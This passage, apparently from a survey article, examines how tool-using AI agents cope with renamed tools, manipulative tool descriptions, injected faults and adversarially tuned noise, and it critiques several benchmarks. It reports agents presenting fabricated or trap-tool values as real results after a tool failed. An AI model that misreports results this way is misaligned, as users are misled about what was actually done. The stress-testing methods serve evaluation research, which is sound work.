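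Fine-tuning raised IR in SciWorld from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma3-4B and from 0.53 to 2.65 for Qwen3-8B, which is consistent with the drops there. The highest value, 15.50, comes from an AgentLM model in AgentBench's ALFWorld, where the edit changed output labels, not tool names. That value also depends heavily on α, rising to 29.81 when α is 0.5 and falling to 8.34 when α is 2. An agent that made about 14.5 calls per task, all in the old form, would produce almost exactly these three numbers, because the ratio is then 1 + n_old/α. Once an agent uses only old names, IR mostly measures how many calls it makes, so comparisons of IR between long and short tasks are unreliable.

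In WebShop, the two AgentLM models tested had IRs of 1.00 and 0.93, so they showed no preference for old names, even though renaming hurt them most in that environment. They may have taken whichever name came first, or made so few calls that α dominated the ratio. Raw call counts for each name order would show which explanation is right.

### Names that mislead

In earlier work, Ye and colleagues (2024) scrambled tool names to build RoTBench, which has 105 requests and 568 tools. They tested ToolLLaMA, NexusRaven, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers have all long since replaced. They scored each call in stages, first on the choice of tool, then on the parameters, then on the parameters' values.

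GPT-4 chose the right tool in 80.00% of the clean cases and in 84.29% of the cases in a set where the edits reversed names or replaced them with random strings. Its accuracy fell to 60.00% in a set where the edits shuffled names among the tools, and to 58.10% in one that combined edits to tools and parameters. People scored 88.57% in the clean set and 85.71% in each of the last two. In the shop, renaming `find_order` to `cancel_order` is a much harsher test than renaming it to `z1`, because a shuffled name is misleading rather than just uninformative. Half of the cases in the shuffled set changed parameters instead of tool names, so the drop to 60.00% probably understates the effect of shuffling names.

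Small misspellings reduced GPT-3.5's selection accuracy from 75.24% to 59.05%, a larger drop than random strings caused. Ye and colleagues attribute such drops to the GPT models' tendency to correct errors. For example, if a tool is named `cancel_ordr`, a model that corrects the spelling calls `cancel_order`, which doesn't exist.

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, doubt that such tests reveal much about deployment, because developers can usually keep names and descriptions informative. They make the same point about ToolSandbox, a 2024 benchmark by Lu and colleagues whose changes to the tools included adding distractors. The objection has force against claims about everyday reliability, but less against the claim that an agent reads descriptions. It also doesn't help a developer whose agent depends on tools that another company maintains.

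### Rephrased requests and longer tool lists

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor instead tested changes that a developer can't easily control. They took 200 single-turn cases from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard set of tool-calling tests, and had a language model rephrase each request. In a separate test, they kept the original requests but added related tools, which raised the average number of tools per case from 2.7 to 5.6. They ran nine models, including Llama 3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. Rephrasing lowered accuracy by 7 to 17.5 points, and adding tools lowered it by 1 to 7.5 points. These ranges exclude Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose reported scores don't match its reported percentages.

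Most of the larger number seems to come from the scoring. Rephrasing changed "Miami,Florida" to "Miami,FL" in a weather request, and the models passed on "Miami, FL", which wasn't on the list of accepted answers. Between 70% and 90% of the errors after rephrasing were mismatched values like this one. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor blame exact-match scoring for most of these failures. A tester who rewords the shop request has to check that it still contains "no longer needed", or accept other wordings of the reason.

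The failures with longer lists look more like real mistakes, such as calling the wrong function or calling two where one would do. But here too the scoring may be too strict. One agent, asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, fetched the whole league table. The table contains the answer, but Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor count this as a failure because a more specific tool was available. They had filtered out new tools that duplicated the original one, but a tool that isn't a duplicate can still do the job. A check on the final answer would have counted this case as a success.

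### Wording and position in the list

When two tools can do the same job, the wording of their descriptions strongly affects which one a model picks. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two identical tools, but added a sentence to one description that called the tool the most effective for its purpose and urged its use whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used the tool with the added sentence correctly in 78.3% of cases and the other in 10.5%. For o4-mini, the figures were 87.2% and 0.0%. The study also tested GPT-4o-mini and seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

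Claims about the tool affected GPT-4.1's choices most. When the description added that a function "is actively maintained", GPT-4.1 used the edited tool in 79.7% of cases and the original in 18.6%, although the phrase doesn't describe what the function does. Ordinary paraphrasing had much less effect. When a model rewrote descriptions in a professional tone, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool in 50.6% of cases and the original in 45.7%.

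These changes shifted which tool the model preferred but hardly affected its success rate. With the strongest single sentence, GPT-4.1 called at least one tool correctly in 78.9% of cases, compared with 81.0% when the tools' descriptions were identical. In the shop example, a boastful description would do little harm if both tools cancelled orders. But if that description belonged to `hold_order`, the model might call it instead of cancelling, and the customer's order might stay open.

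Faghih and colleagues found that even when two tools had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the one listed first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second. The researchers therefore ran every later comparison in both orders. A tester who adds `hold_order` should also test both orders, because putting it above `cancel_order` moves `cancel_order` down the list as well as making the list longer.

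### Changes that real services make

Chattopadhyay and colleagues looked for these edits in the change notes of Notion, a note-taking service, and Stripe, a payments company. Of 11 items from 2022 to 2026, six involved documentation or parameters, including a parameter that Stripe renamed in 2025. Three resembled adding or merging neighbouring tools, and two were larger restructurings outside the scope of their test. They picked the items by hand and didn't run a model on the old and new versions, so the audit shows that such changes happen, but not how often they happen or how much harm they do.

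They designed their own edits for the experiments. On 300 dialogues, Qwen3.5-9B lost 1.3 points when only the descriptions changed, 0.7 when only the parameters changed, 4.7 when one distractor tool was added, and 5.0 with all the edits together. The 0.7 points amount to two dialogues, and the model's score on the unedited tools varied by a point between runs, so the parameter edit had no measurable effect. The distractor caused a larger drop, but each dialogue originally came with a single tool, so adding another meant the model had to choose between tools. This is probably a bigger change than adding a tool to a list of twenty.

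This is compatible with the PIPE results because Chattopadhyay and colleagues left the correct tool's name unchanged and had not fine-tuned the model on runs with the original tools. When they tested GPT-4o-mini on 200 BFCL cases with heavier edits, including three distractors, its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 84.0%. The commercial models in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well a current flagship model would handle such changes.

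How the harness handles errors can matter as much as the edit. On the same 200 cases, the heavier edits made Qwen3.5-9B fail 45 that it had previously got right. In all 45, an automatic check could detect that the call was invalid or incomplete. When the harness returned a description of the error and requested a corrected call, the model fixed 33 of the 45. In a separate run, asking again without describing the error raised accuracy only from 59.0% to 61.0%. A test that scores only the first call would count all 45 as failures, even if the deployed shop agent would get an error message and fix most of them.

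## Changing what tools return and when they fail

The agent reads a tool's name and description before it starts work, but a tool's result doesn't exist until the agent calls the tool. A tester therefore has to change results during the run, which engineers call fault injection.

### Injecting a fault

Suppose the shop agent calls `find_order("W1042")`. The harness intercepts the call and checks it against a rule that the tester wrote beforehand. If the call matches, the harness returns a prepared result, logs what it did, and lets the agent carry on with that result in its history. Other calls go through to the shop as usual. A rule for a simple timeout might look like this:

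```
tool:       find_order
trigger:    first call in the run
executes:   no
returns:    "Error: request timed out after 30s"
lasts:      one call
```

The log matters because an agent that never calls `find_order` never meets the fault, and its run is really a second clean run.

The trigger determines which calls fail and how often. Zhou and colleagues always put the fault in the first call, but *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) draws the outcome of each call at random, with a 60% chance of a normal result and at most five random faults per run. Even if each call has only a 5% chance of failing, about 40% of ten-call runs contain at least one fault (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). A small open model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, passed about 64% of the retail tasks without faults, 53.2% with a 5% fault rate and 21.6% with a 40% rate, so a reported drop is hard to interpret without the fault rate.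 Chen and colleagues describe the 40% setting as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how often real services fail.

The `executes` line matters for any tool that changes data. If `cancel_order` times out, the request may never have arrived, or the shop may have cancelled the order and lost the confirmation. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, a call that returns an error has never executed, so the agent can always repeat it safely. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. The simplification favours agents that retry without checking, because it leaves out the case that *Callability Is Not Operability* injects, where the call executes but the reply is lost. Cancelling W1042 twice would probably do no harm, but refunding it twice would. A tester can run one version where the failed call executed and one where it didn't, and have the verifier count how many times the action took effect.

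A tool can also return a believable but wrong record with no error message. Chen and colleagues empty some fields, change a status to an earlier one (from "delivered" to "pending", for example) or shift a number by 10–25%. An agent often can't tell that such a value is wrong by looking at it. If `find_order` returns "pending" for an order that has shipped, and `cancel_order` then accepts the cancellation, the agent has followed the policy as well as it could. The test is fair only if the agent can discover the truth another way, such as from a tracking tool or a rejection by `cancel_order`.

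### What lies behind AgentRobustBench's averages

*AgentRobustBench* covers both static edits and runtime faults. Zhou and colleagues took 199 single-turn tasks from five existing benchmarks and applied each of their 22 perturbations wherever a benchmark's format allowed it, which produced 3,721 samples including the clean tasks. They tested 20 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and one commercial model, o4-mini, from 2025.

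| What changes | Edits | Samples | Typical drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request and descriptions | 4 | 796 | under 5 points for every model |
| Extra tools, mostly with duplicate names | 6 | 836 | 10 to 20 points for most models |
| Text about a tool's cost or speed, and tool names | 6 | 696 | about 40 points |
| Runtime errors | 6 | 1,194 | about 30 points |

These averages combine edits with very different effects. In the first row, typos in the request lowered the models' scores by 3 to 13 points, while rewording the descriptions of tools and parameters never lowered them by more than 5. Some of the typos may also have changed the task. The instructions for generating them prohibited changes to proper nouns, but an audit of 50 examples found a hospital booking with "Jonh" and "Dr. Smmith", which makes the correct arguments uncertain.

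The 40-point drop is less reliable than it seems because the clean and perturbed accuracies come from different sets of tasks. Zhou and colleagues subtract accuracy on the perturbed samples from accuracy on all 199 clean tasks, but the six metadata edits have only 116 samples each on average, since many tasks have no version with misleading metadata. The drop could be too large or too small if the tasks that do have such a version are harder or easier than the others.

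Two of the six metadata edits, which abbreviate the correct tool's name, also account for much of the drop. The o4-mini model lost about 60 points under each, compared with an average of about 13 under the other four. In one example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the clean tool list includes `country_info.capital`. The edit adds `cou_info.cap` as the only accepted answer, so a model that still calls `country_info.capital` fails. Zhou and colleagues see this as a bias towards familiar names, since only the description identifies the new tool as the right one. However, the user doesn't mention cost or speed, and it's hard to see why they would object to the original tool. For o4-mini at least, misleading metadata had a moderate effect, and a debatable answer key probably accounts for much of the rest of the drop.

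### Should a retry earn full credit?

The runtime tests reward a correct retry and give no credit for giving up, whatever the error. In one failed run, a customer asked for an account balance and supplied a user token. After a timeout, the model asked for the token again instead of repeating the call. Retrying was clearly better there, but the rule makes less sense for some other errors.

| Error returned after the first call | o4-mini's drop (points) | Qwen3-14B's drop (points) |
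|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| Server error | 9.5 | 11.6 |
| Malformed response | 4.0 | 15.1 |
| Schema mismatch | 18.6 | 34.2 |
| Rate limit exceeded | 63.8 | 25.6 |
| Credentials rejected | 61.3 | 61.8 |

For most models, including both in the table, Zhou and colleagues' detailed results contradict their claim that the type of error matters little compared with the choice of model. Without the rate-limit and credential errors, o4-mini's average drop would be about 10 points instead of 27.6. Stopping is a reasonable response to rejected credentials, because an agent can't renew them. An agent that has exceeded a per-minute limit should wait, but the test gives it no way to do so. All six faults in the test are temporary, so a retry would work, but the error messages don't indicate this.

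Zhou and colleagues describe the schema fault in two ways. In their list of perturbations, it is a notice that a parameter is "no longer valid", but in the message they print for the harness, it is a tool response that didn't match its declared output format. Repeating the call may be reasonable after a bad response, but the agent should change the call if a parameter has been retired. The answer key accepts only the original call, so a model that correctly changed its call after such a notice could fail.

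A tester can fix this by making the error message consistent with the answer key. To reward a retry after a login failure, the tester could use a message that the login service is briefly unavailable. If the message is that the credentials have expired, an agent that honestly reports the problem to the user should pass.

Larger models weren't consistently more robust. LoopTool-32B lost 39.6 points to runtime errors, while the 8B version lost 29.6. The answer key doesn't fully explain this gap, because the larger model also lost more after plain timeouts (23.6 points against 1.5), where retrying is reasonable.

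The faults also disappear after one call, which makes recovery easier. When Zhou and colleagues let a timeout recur up to three times, one 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. None of the six faults is silent, but they list some silent ones for future versions, including tools that report success without changing anything. They found a bug report describing such a failure, in which an agent repeated the same click at least four times.

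### Giving the agent another way through

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, test whether agents can find another route when a tool breaks. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks. Each task is a graph in which the nodes are tool calls and the arrows show which calls need another call's output. The tasks come in four levels of 100 each:

- a straight line of about five calls, with no alternatives;
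- a similar line in which other tools can replace one step;
- a graph in which groups of steps can replace other groups;
- a longer graph, averaging 11 calls, that combines several of these patterns.

Zhu and colleagues list every valid route before a language model writes the user's request, so they know which alternatives exist when a tool fails.

Every task runs without faults and with each of four kinds of fault, which are either explicit or silent and either temporary or permanent. After a temporary fault, the agent can repeat the call. After a permanent one, it has to switch to another route, or stop gracefully if there is no other route.

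When several tools can do the same job, a fault in only one of them can miss some agents. If the shop also had a `find_orders_by_email` tool, for example, an agent that happened to start with it would avoid a fault in `find_order`. ToolMaze attaches the fault to the whole group of interchangeable tools, so whichever one the agent calls first fails and the others keep working. Every model gets the same faulty response on a given task.

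The table gives success rates for two of the nine models. In the rows marked "with hint", the agent's prompt includes information about possible tool failures.

| Model | No fault | Explicit, temporary | Explicit, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00% | 49.00% | 27.00% | 5.75% | 6.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with hint | 76.25% | 75.50% | 39.50% | 27.75% | 25.25% |
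| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.25% | 59.75% | 30.00% | 6.75% | 9.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with hint | 68.75% | 65.25% | 42.50% | 43.25% | 34.00% |

The hint removed almost all of Claude's 28-point drop after temporary errors, so that drop reflected Claude's default behavior more than its ability. Permanent errors remained difficult even with the hint. For silent faults, the hint helped Gemini much more than Claude, but both still lost over 25 points. The fault-free runs also included the hint, so it doesn't confound the comparison.

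Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures on silent faults to too much trust in tool results. This is plausible when the wrong value is absurd, such as their example of a negative stock count. It's less convincing when the value looks normal and the agent can't check it against another source, so the results depend on how many of the injected values an agent could have caught. The explicit errors can mislead too. Zhu and colleagues give HTTP 404 as an example of both temporary and permanent faults, but an agent that reads a 404 in its usual sense of "not found" would have no reason to retry the call, even when the fault is temporary.

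ToolMaze also reports a recovery rate, the share of runs encountering the fault that recover from it. This keeps an agent's earlier mistakes from counting as failures to recover. But it can make a weak agent look better than it is, because the agent may reach the faulty step only on easier tasks. The overall success rate should appear next to it.

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolBench-X, which also tests agents in unreliable tool environments. Chen and colleagues consider it the closest benchmark to their own in how it injects faults. In their comparison, ToolBench-X includes timeouts, server errors and schema changes, but not rate limits, rejected credentials or stale data. They say their work adds control over the kind of recovery a task requires.

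### Retry, switch or stop

Random faults make recovery hard to judge. Suppose `find_order` fails and the agent calls it again. The agent looks robust if the random draw clears the fault, but the same decision looks poor if the fault persists. *BENCH2ROBUST* therefore sets in advance whether the agent can recover. The "retry" scenario never permanently blocks a necessary tool. The "switch" scenario blocks one route for the whole run but leaves an equivalent one open. The "stop" scenario blocks every route. Tools that are not blocked still fail at random.

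Chen and colleagues use the "stop" scenario only in training, because the original benchmarks give no credit for correctly stopping. Their results therefore cover retrying and switching, but provide little evidence about whether an agent stops when it should.

The tests covered seven models on ten sets of customer-service and function-calling tasks. Adding faults lowered performance in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points. The exception was a gain of 6 points on a set of only 50 tasks, which is within the noise. A model's score without faults was a poor predictor of the size of its drop. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, GLM-4.7's pass rate fell from 60.5% to 29.8% with faults, while MiniMax-M2.5's fell only from 64.9% to 56.1%.

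Adding five alternative retail tools raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success under faults from 20.1% to 31.9%. Some of that gain may not come from better recovery, because the new tools also make ordinary work easier. One, for example, checks in a single call whether items are available. A run without faults on the same larger set of tools would separate the two effects, but Chen and colleagues report only one fault-free score for each model.

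They also tried to improve recovery by adding a block of text to the prompt, which they call Bayesian Tool Memory. It contains a map of alternative tools, some rules (such as retrying at least once) and an estimate, for each tool and error, of how often a run still succeeds after that error. The estimate is the mean of a Beta distribution:

P = α / (α + β)

Here α tracks the runs that recovered and β tracks those that did not. On 402 held-out retail tasks with the original tools, the added text raised the model's success rate under faults from 20.1% to 36.9%. Reinforcement learning without the text at test time raised it to 26.4%, and using both raised it to 40.8%.

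Most of the benefit of the text seems to come from the map and the rules. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, they raised success from 23.2% to 33.7% with the estimates held at uninformative values. Adding estimates from earlier runs raised it to 37.8%, and updating them during the test raised it to 41.6%. The results with fixed estimates are easier to apply to deployment, because the updates make each run depend on the ones before it and use the benchmark's own evaluation of each finished run, which a deployed shop agent wouldn't usually get.

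The results for different faults also seem to conflict with ToolMaze, where silent faults did far more damage than explicit ones. Without the added text, Qwen3-4B-Thinking passed 12.4% of runs with a timeout but 33.8% of runs with a silently altered value. One likely reason is that the small model often gives up after an error. In one run, it handed the customer to a human after a single malformed response, although it could have looked the customer up by email. A silently altered value, such as a wrong price, may not affect the database change that the verifier checks. The figures also come from runs that could contain several faults, so they don't isolate the effect of each type.

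Advising the agent to retry helps mainly when it can see that something failed. The advice raised the success rate after timeouts to 32.5%, but lowered it from 33.8% to 29.2% when tools returned altered values.

### When the reliable tool changes during a session

A service can also start to fail partway through a session, after the agent has used it successfully many times. Ye adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The main version has three groups of five tools that do the same scheduling job. Only one group is reliable at a time, and calls to the others fail. The tool descriptions don't indicate which group is reliable, and they stay the same when the reliable group changes.

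Each session lasts 90 turns. Group A is reliable for the first 15 turns, and then group B is. After turn 40, the session branches into three copies: A becomes reliable again in one, the previously useless group C becomes reliable in another, and B stays reliable in the third, which is the no-shift control. After turn 65, only the copies that switched to A or C branch again. Because the copies share their first 40 turns, the tester can compare what the agent does after a shift with what it would have done without one.

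Ye ran four models 16 times each in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness. In each table cell, the first number is the share of tool-group calls that went to the reliable group after the first branching, and the percentage is the share of turns in which the agent completed the task.

| Model | B stays reliable (control) | Back to A | On to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-pro | 0.86, 94% | 0.53, 75% | 0.40, 66% |
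| gpt-5.5 | 0.52, 98% | 0.52, 100% | 0.25, 87% |
| mimo-v2.5 | 0.40, 100% | 0.82, 99% | 0.17, 60% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 0.70, 80% | 0.74, 74% | 0.23, 39% |

gpt-5.5's share after the return to A is 0.52, the same as in the control, so the return didn't cause it and it isn't evidence of slow adaptation. The model routinely calls other groups alongside the reliable one, and a turn still counts as complete if at least one call goes to the reliable group. mimo-v2.5 uses group A more after the return than it uses B in the control, where nothing changes, which suggests that it formed a preference for A early in the session. All four models completed fewer tasks when C became reliable. Ye swapped the groups' roles to check that this drop came from C being new and not from its tools.

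Ye's main score, set-shifting accuracy, multiplies the shares from the windows after each shift:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

An agent that sends half of its calls to the reliable group after each of two boundaries scores 0.25. The score falls as boundaries accumulate, so scores are comparable only between models at the same point in the schedule. An agent that calls all three groups on every turn would complete every task but score about 0.11 after two boundaries. Whether this penalty is a problem depends on what the extra calls cost.

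How many tool groups a model calls also depends on what their descriptions imply. In a version with five cloud-storage groups, Ye described them either as competing providers or as complementary parts of one service. gpt-5.5 called an average of 1.15 groups per turn under the competing description and all five on every turn under the complementary one. Calling every group is reasonable when each appears to supply different information, so gpt-5.5's Φ of 0.00 under the complementary description doesn't show that it failed to notice the shifts.

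Ye found that some models did much better when told to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. On the scheduling tasks, this instruction raised gpt-5.5's average Φ from 0.14 to 0.86 and deepseek-v4-pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. Mimo-v2.5's average rose only from 0.13 to 0.15, and the model missed the reliable group more often when that group was new.

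## Changing the request, the context and the structure of the task

Customers phrase requests differently, leave out details and change the subject. A tester can imitate this by editing what the simulated customer says and leaving the tools alone. In every row below, the goal is still to cancel W1042 because it is no longer needed.

| Edit | What the customer says | What the tester has to ensure |
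|---|---|---|
| None | "Please cancel order W1042. It's no longer needed." | |
| Rewording | "Can you call off W1042 for me? It's no longer needed." | The order number and reason survive |
| Omitted detail | "Please cancel my order. It's no longer needed." | The customer gives the number when asked |
| Irrelevant background | The clean request in the middle of a story about moving house | The story contains no second request |
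| Earlier conversation | Four turns about the delivery date of order W0977, then the clean request | The goal state leaves W0977 unchanged |
| Contradiction | "Cancel W1042. Actually, keep it. No, cancel it, it's no longer needed." | The last instruction is clear |

Some of these edits change more than one thing. Omitting the order number adds a turn to the conversation and relies on the simulated customer, usually a language model, to supply the number correctly, so the tester should log whether it did. The conversation about W0977 makes the history longer and introduces a second order number that the agent could confuse with the first. A version with equally long small talk and no second number would show whether the added length or the second number makes the agent perform worse.

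### Noisy conversations in AgentNoiseBench

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make similar edits to τ²-bench and VitaBench, another benchmark with simulated users. They searched logs of real conversations with agents for problems that were both common and damaging. On the user's side, they found ambiguous instructions, contradictions, redundant information, drifting topics and attempts to test the limits of the agent's knowledge. On the tool side, they found failed calls and results that were incomplete, wrong, misleading or padded with irrelevant content.

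During a run, a language model rewrites the user's messages or the tools' results to add this noise. The researchers leave that model's weights alone and tune only its instructions, θ, looking for the version that does the most damage:

θ* = arg max L_deg(A_ref, G(x; θ)), where G(x; θ) must leave the task solvable

Here x is the original message or result, G is the rewriting model, A_ref is a strong reference agent such as OpenAI's o3, and L_deg is the drop in that agent's performance. The researchers then freeze θ* and use it for every agent they test.

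Because Wang and colleagues tune the noise to be harmful, the results don't estimate how much ordinary customers would lower an agent's success rate. Requiring the task to be solvable also doesn't guarantee that the goal stays fixed. If the customer drifts from cancelling an order to exchanging it, the task is still solvable but has a different correct outcome. Wang and colleagues intend the original objective to stay the same, and anyone copying the method should check separately that it does.

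The table gives success rates for four models in their reasoning modes, with averages calculated from the published scores for all 25 model configurations.

| Model | τ²-bench: clean | User noise | Tool noise | VitaBench: clean | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 72% | 61% | 53% | 45% | 45% |
| Qwen3-Max | 87% | 78% | 56% | 47% | 40% | 34% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73% | 65% | 57% | 51% | 41% | 41% |
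| o3 | 70% | 68% | 57% | 50% | 44% | 46% |
| Average of 25 configurations | 63.6% | 56.5% | 41.8% | 41.4% | 33.5% | 31.8% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. On τ²-bench, tool noise lowered scores by about 22 points on average, and user noise by about 7. On VitaBench, the drops were about 10 and 8 points, and five configurations, including o3, lost slightly more under user noise. The comparison also depends on how harsh each kind of noise is, and there is no common scale for comparing their severity. The researchers suggest that the user simulator may be harder to control.

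They also propose a stricter score, under which a run succeeds only if the final outcome is correct and every step was valid. This catches agents that reach the right answer by luck, but it can also fail an agent that misreads a vague request and then corrects itself. A drop calculated with this score means little unless the clean runs are scored the same way.

### Changing the plan

A task also has a structure, which a tester can draw as a dependency graph, with an arrow from each step to any step that needs its result. The shop's graph has one arrow, from `find_order` to `cancel_order`, because the agent needs the order's status before it may cancel. To reverse the arrow, the tester could change the tools so that `cancel_order` only opens a request, and `find_order` needs the request's number to finish the job:

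```
clean:     find_order(order_id)            -> status
           cancel_order(order_id, reason)  -> cancels the order if pending

reversed:  cancel_order(order_id, reason)  -> request number
           find_order(request_number)      -> cancels the order if pending
```

Both versions take two calls and end with W1042 cancelled. The descriptions have to explain the new order, and the tester must also remove the old policy of checking the status first, since no agent could follow it. Other structural edits change the number of calls:

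| Edit | In the shop | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra step | The agent must call a new tool, `verify_customer`, before `find_order` | 3 |
| Shortcut | A new tool, `cancel_if_pending`, does both jobs | 1 |
| Changed rule | Agents may now cancel processed orders, and W1042 is one | 2 |
| New domain | The same plan with `find_appointment` and `cancel_appointment` at a clinic | 2 |

Errors accumulate over steps, so an extra tool call can lower an agent's success rate even if the agent has no difficulty with the new structure.

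### Four tiers of edits

Lv and colleagues tested all of these edits except the extra step. They call the problem of using tools under shifts like these OpenAgent. Their simulator contains records of places in Beijing, and they replaced the names and phone numbers with random strings so that a model couldn't answer from memory. Twelve tools look up details such as coordinates and districts, or calculate distances and ticket prices. The tasks take one to six steps.

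The study compares two agents that both started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One learned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked examples. The other learned by reinforcement learning (RL), attempting tasks and receiving a reward weighted 80% for the right answer and 20% for the right format. The study used 6,050 training samples and 880 evaluation samples. The table gives accuracy for both agents at the end of training and for the original model. Where Lv and colleagues edited one tool at a time, the figure is the average over those tests.

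| Tier | Edit | Original model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | None | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Perception | Rephrased or vaguer request | 20.9% | 78.3% | 74.8% |
| | Irrelevant background | 14.0% | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| | New keyword in the call format | 31.8% | 81.6% | 92.4% |
| | Synonym for a tool's name | 27.2% | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| | Random tool name | 22.4% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| | Tool-name trap | 20.8% | 49.8% | 68.7% |
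| Interaction | Result in a new layout | 29.3% | 82.2% | 90.5% |
| | Error message | 22.2% | 55.3% | 67.7% |
| | Empty result | 19.8% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| | Redirection to another tool | 23.1% | 57.3% | 89.1% |
| | Redirection to another value | 29.5% | 57.6% | 83.7% |
| Reasoning | Changed rule | 29.2% | 72.7% | 92.4% |
| | New shortcut tool | 28.7% | 81.0% | 90.2% |
| | Reversed dependencies | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% |
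| Internalization | New domain, same plan | 26.8% | 59.2% | 87.8% |

**Perception.** The SFT agent coped better with changes to the request. Irrelevant background lowered its score by 7 points and the RL agent's by 30. In one example, a two-sentence question about a phone number was padded with pleasantries to about a hundred words. Lv and colleagues generally find that RL generalises better, but their discussion of this tier is mostly about tool names and doesn't explain this exception.

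The RL agent did better when tool names changed. In the tool-name trap, the familiar tool now only returns a fixed value for connectivity tests, according to its new description, and a new tool does the familiar tool's old job. In one failed run, an agent restated the warning that the tool always returned the distance from Beijing to Shanghai, called it anyway and submitted the result as the distance between two other places.

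**Interaction.** The two agents differed most when an error message specified the next step. In one test, the distance tool rejected a call and reported that its `mode` argument now had to be 3. The RL agent repeated the call with the new value. The SFT agent acknowledged the update, invented a meaning for it and looked up an unrelated phone number.

To measure this behaviour, Lv and colleagues define an Active Exploration Score:

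AES = e^−(n_old − 1)

where n_old counts the attempts with the old tool or value, so an agent that switches after one failure scores 1. When the message named a replacement tool, the RL agent scored 0.99 to 1.00 and the SFT agent 0.12 to 0.32. But the formula would also give 1 to an agent that made one failed call and then invented an answer, so the low SFT scores must depend on a further rule that the definition leaves out. Anyone reusing the metric should give runs that never adapt a score of zero explicitly.

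**Reasoning.** The RL agent's performance did not drop when the discount factor for adult tickets changed from 0.5 to 0.1. In one run, the SFT agent received a discounted price of 18.8 and correctly stated the new factor, but calculated the full price as 94 instead of 188. Using 0.2, the old factor for children's tickets, would give 94.

New shortcut tools barely affected accuracy, so measuring only success would not reveal how differently the SFT and RL agents used them. The SFT agent made only about 1% of its calls to the new tools, compared with 4% to 15% for the RL agent. The SFT agent's average number of calls per task stayed at about 2.9, while the RL agent's fell from 2.68 to as low as 2.49.

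Both agents kept only about 48% of their clean accuracy when the dependencies were reversed. During training, a place's name led to its coordinates, the coordinates to its phone number, and the phone number back to its name. The test reversed all three dependencies, and both agents often acted as if the old order still held. The paper's summary table gives smaller losses on this test than the detailed results used here. The near-tie between the methods may also depend on the choice of checkpoint, since the SFT agent scored only 15.1% at the second-to-last one.

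Besides the order, this test changes the name of at least one tool, from `caller_id_lookup` to `search_tel_by_name`. It also changes how many calls some tasks need. Finding coordinates from a name now takes two calls instead of one, and finding a phone number from a name takes one instead of two.

**Internalization.** When the task changed from finding places to a medical setting, the RL agent's score fell by less than 4 points and the SFT agent's by 23. The SFT agent may have remembered the plan but struggled with the tool names. All twelve tools had new names, and giving just one tool a random name had already lowered the agent's score by 17 points. Testing it in the medical setting with the old tool names would show whether the drop came from the new names or from a failure to carry over the plan.

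This tier also includes the unsolvable tasks. After a fatal tool error, the original model refused in 12.2% of cases and the SFT agent in 0.2%. The RL agent also rarely refused, but it failed differently. The SFT agent claimed to have calculated a distance of 10,343.2 metres with a tool that had just returned a message that it was unavailable. The RL agent mentioned the problem and then assumed a distance of about 10,000 metres. Both answers are wrong, but the RL agent's reply warns the user that the number is a guess. In other runs, the RL agent correctly declined to answer.

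### What the comparison shows about training

Lv and colleagues attribute the differences to how the agents learned. In SFT, the worked examples contain only successful calls, so the agent learns to carry on regardless of what a tool returns. In RL, an agent that ignores an error loses reward, so it learns to read results and descriptions. This explanation fits the redirection tests well, but the study can't establish that it holds for SFT and RL in general.

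The original model, however, already adapted to redirection before any of this training, scoring between 0.72 and 1.00 on the tool-redirection version of the AES. RL may have preserved an existing ability that SFT damaged. Under the tool-name trap, too, the RL agent kept about 75% of its clean accuracy and the original model about 71%, compared with 61% for the SFT agent. SFT also used a learning rate 30 times as high as RL's, so the SFT agent may simply have moved further from the original model, although learning rates aren't directly comparable between the two methods.

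The training data also differed, in that only the RL agent encountered error codes during training. When Lv and colleagues added perturbed runs to the fine-tuning data, a method they call Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning, most of the performance losses disappeared. This suggests that the SFT agent's clean examples caused the losses more than imitation itself did.

They also report that robustness declines as training continues, but their detailed results for SFT don't consistently show this. Between steps 200 and 800, the SFT agent's accuracy rose for all three tools, both under the trap and under random names. Its clean accuracy rose too, but in both tests the agent kept a larger share of that accuracy at step 800 than at step 200 for two of the three tools.

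To check whether the results were specific to simulated tools, the researchers replaced the distance calculator with a live driving-distance service and retrained both agents. The main patterns held. But both experiments used the same 7-billion-parameter model, the same kinds of task and one training recipe for each method. Many developers now combine SFT and RL, and the study doesn't include an agent trained that way.

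### Separating a new structure from a harder task

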